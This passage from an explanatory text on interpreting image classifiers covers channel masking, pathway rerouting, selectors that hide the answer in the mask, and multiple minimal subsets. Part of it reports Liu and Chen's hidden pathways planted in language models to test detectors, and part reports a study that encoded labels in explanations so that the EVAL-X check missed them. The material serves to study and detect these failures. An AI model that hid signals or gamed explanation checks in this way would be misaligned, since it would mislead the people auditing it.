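A search within one layer can't activate an inactive channel in that layer. The earlier layers run as usual, so the channel's map is already zero everywhere, and multiplying it by 0 or 1 leaves it at zero. Channel 6 of the six-channel network, for example, adds nothing in any of the 64 subsets. Masking several layers can activate inactive units in later layers, because a change in one layer changes the input to the next. Even within a single layer, the replacement value must be zero, because replacing an inactive channel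 with its average makes it active.

Masking can still change how the later layers behave. Suppose a search covers only the first layer of the four-unit network and keeps only $b$. Unit $d$ becomes active, and the score is again exactly 3. The search would return {$b$} as a sufficient subset, although $b$ lowered the score on the original image. This can't happen if only average pooling and a linear layer follow the mask.

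Grant and colleagues use "hidden pathways" to mean routes that only an intervention activates. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to test methods for detecting them. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they don't change the models' answers. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

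On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of how far the altered activations were from normal did worse than guessing at detecting the problem. They scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen's own check limits every unit in the later layers to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, runs the model again and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

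How often this happens without planted pathways seems to depend on the model and the intervention. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of learned intervention on a grammar task. Learned interventions also tended to use planted pathways, which is a reason to be careful with channel masks found by optimization.

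The same idea gives a check for channels in earlier layers. If the mask activates later units that were inactive on the original image, the subset may be misleading. The program can hold those units at zero and run the later layers again. In the four-unit network, this reduces the score from 3 to 0 when only $b$ is kept, but leaves it at 12 when only $a$ is kept. A subset that passes could still mislead, because its score may rely on an unusual combination of active units.

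### Reaching the prediction through other channels

A heatmap can also reach the right prediction by another route, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. To measure it, they compute the heatmap's insertion score twice, once with all channels on ($A$) and once without the channels that supported the original prediction ($A_{-S}$):

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

A $\rho$ near 1 means that the heatmap's score hardly depends on those channels. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet images per network.

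| Heatmap | Insertion, VGG16 | $\rho$, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | $\rho$, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| Optimized for insertion, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Optimized, activations kept close to the original | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

The unconstrained optimizer has by far the best insertion scores but also by far the highest $\rho$. Switching off the same number of random channels in the VGG16 gave an average $\rho$ of about 0.995, so the number of channels does not explain the drop for Grad-CAM.

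A second test started from a black image. The unconstrained optimizer made the CNNs predict the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of trials, although the image contained no evidence for any class. The constrained version in the table blocks every step that would push an activation further from its value on the original photograph. It succeeded in about 0.1% of trials or fewer on most of the networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50.

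A looser version blocks only steps that would activate units inactive on the original image. On the VGG16, this was enough to lower $\rho$ to 0.423, with an insertion score of 0.566. Much of the rerouting therefore seems to involve activating inactive units, as in the pruning study. Another version had a similar $\rho$ of 0.424 but still produced the requested class from black images in 95.2% of trials, so an ordinary value of $\rho$ doesn't rule out the problem.

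$\rho$ also depends on when the greedy search for supporting channels stops, normally when the class's probability has halved. For Grad-CAM on the last block of the VGG16, $\rho$ was 0.246 when the search continued until the probability fell to a quarter of its original value, and 0.522 when it stopped at three quarters. The unconstrained optimizer had a much higher $\rho$ in all nine combinations of layer and stopping point. The measure is therefore useful for comparing methods but has no natural pass mark.

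Zhang and McMillan make the same point, and say that their measures rank methods rather than certify them. They add that $\rho$ depends on a greedy search in one block and on replacing activations with zero, which can create unnatural states. Replacing activations with their mean can give ratios above 1, and Zhang and McMillan haven't tested replacing them with values from other images. They demonstrated the rerouting only for insertion scores and for networks that assign one label per image. In a vision transformer, where they masked patches instead of channels, the ratio did not separate the unconstrained optimizer from two established methods.

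A program can apply the same idea to a subset of channels by removing the supporting channels from it and measuring the score again. In the six-channel network, the greedy search for A stops after channel 2, because switching that channel off lowers A from 0.622 to 0.076. Removing channel 2 lowers the score of the subset {2} from 0.953 to 0.5, the value for an empty set, while {5} stays at 0.622. A subset whose score doesn't fall in this test relies on channels that the search did not find. It may still be a genuine explanation if those channels duplicate the supporting ones, so the next step is to check their contributions in the intact network.

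### An answer hidden in the mask

A trained selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. The risk is greatest when the selector is trained together with a second model, the predictor, that makes predictions from the selected features. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and mostly on iced drinks in warm weather. Temperature always matters because it determines which sales affect profit. But the selector can set temperature to zero on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that zero means warm weather. The predictions stay just as accurate, but the explanation for a warm day leaves out temperature.

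Training rewards the selector for leaving out an important feature if accuracy doesn't suffer, because the penalty on the number of features is lower. Ellinson and colleagues prove that if a feature matters only through which of several ranges it falls in, a selector and predictor can get a lower loss by leaving it out whenever it falls in the most common range. If there are two equally likely ranges, an important feature can be missing from half of the explanations. The proof shows that such a solution exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

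Two older methods, INVASE and L2X, came close to this failure in experiments on three artificial datasets where the sign of one feature decided which formula applied. INVASE identified that feature as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. Hide&Seek, which uses random replacement values that give the predictor no fixed signal, had a median of 100%. In principle, these values should also fit the remaining features, but drawing each one independently worked even when the features were strongly correlated.

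The mask can carry far more than one bit. In *Have We Learned to Explain*, L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel contains little information about a digit, but the selector had already identified the digit from the whole image and encoded its class, one of ten, in the pixel's position.

Tariq and colleagues kept the bird classifier frozen, so this kind of code can't develop in it. Such a code could develop if someone fine-tuned the classifier's later layers together with the selector.

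A selector can determine the answer even when the network is frozen. In the six-channel network, if a selector chose between the masks {2} and {4} by tossing a coin, the toss would determine whether the answer was A or B. This works without a code because the existing weights already tie each channel to certain classes.

In both cases, the prediction depends on the mask instead of the image. The check is again to keep the mask fixed and use activations from photographs of other classes. If the network still predicts the original class for nearly all of them, the choice of channels is enough to produce that prediction. For example, the subset {5} gives A on any image where channel 5 is active, because that channel has a positive weight for A and none for B.

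If the later layers were trained with the selector, a second check is to train a separate evaluator on randomly chosen masks, so that it can't learn the selector's code. *Have We Learned to Explain* proposes this check under the name EVAL-X, but explanations that encode the label can still pass it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately encoded a text classifier's predicted label in its explanations by choosing words typical of that label. On film reviews, the evaluator recovered the label from explanations of only ten tokens (words or parts of words) with up to 83.7% accuracy, which was above the cut-off, so the check didn't detect the encoding.

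### Several equally small subsets

A subset can also mislead by looking like the only explanation. In the six-channel network, {2} and {5} tie for smallest, and a program that stops after finding one won't report the other.

Some evidence on how common this is comes from work on image regions. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides photographs into 49 patches and looks for minimal sets of patches that keep the network's confidence high. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) ran this kind of search on 5,000 ImageNet images, requiring each set to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. About 30% of the images had more than one explanation, where two sets counted as different only if they shared at most one patch. The share for channels could be quite different, since many channels can respond to the same patch.

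*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It also cites *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which found that several circuits generally reproduce the same behaviour in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. A small margin is therefore a warning sign, as is a search that returns a different subset of the same size when it starts elsewhere or tests the channels in another order.

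If a program looks for a second subset only among the remaining channels, it will miss any that shares a channel with the first. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which "tastes" and "good" are enough for a prediction, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing". Removing the first pair also removes "tastes", so the search can't find the second pair. To find overlapping subsets, the program can put the first subset back, exclude one of its members at a time and search again.

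Some alternative subsets work only because other channels have been switched off. Both {2} and {5} work only while channel 4 is off, so neither meets the stricter definition from logic, which requires a subset to work whatever values the other channels take.

Other alternatives are real, as when a seventh channel duplicates channel 2. Then {2, 5}, {5, 7} and {2, 7} all meet the stricter definition, because each pair adds at least 3.5 to the margin, more than the 3 that channel 4 can subtract, and no single channel is enough. No channel belongs to all three pairs, so an explanation that shows only one pair leaves out a channel that matters just as much. The explanation should list the alternatives, or at least give the number found and how many contain each channel. The search will rarely be complete in a layer with 512 channels, so the true number may be higher.
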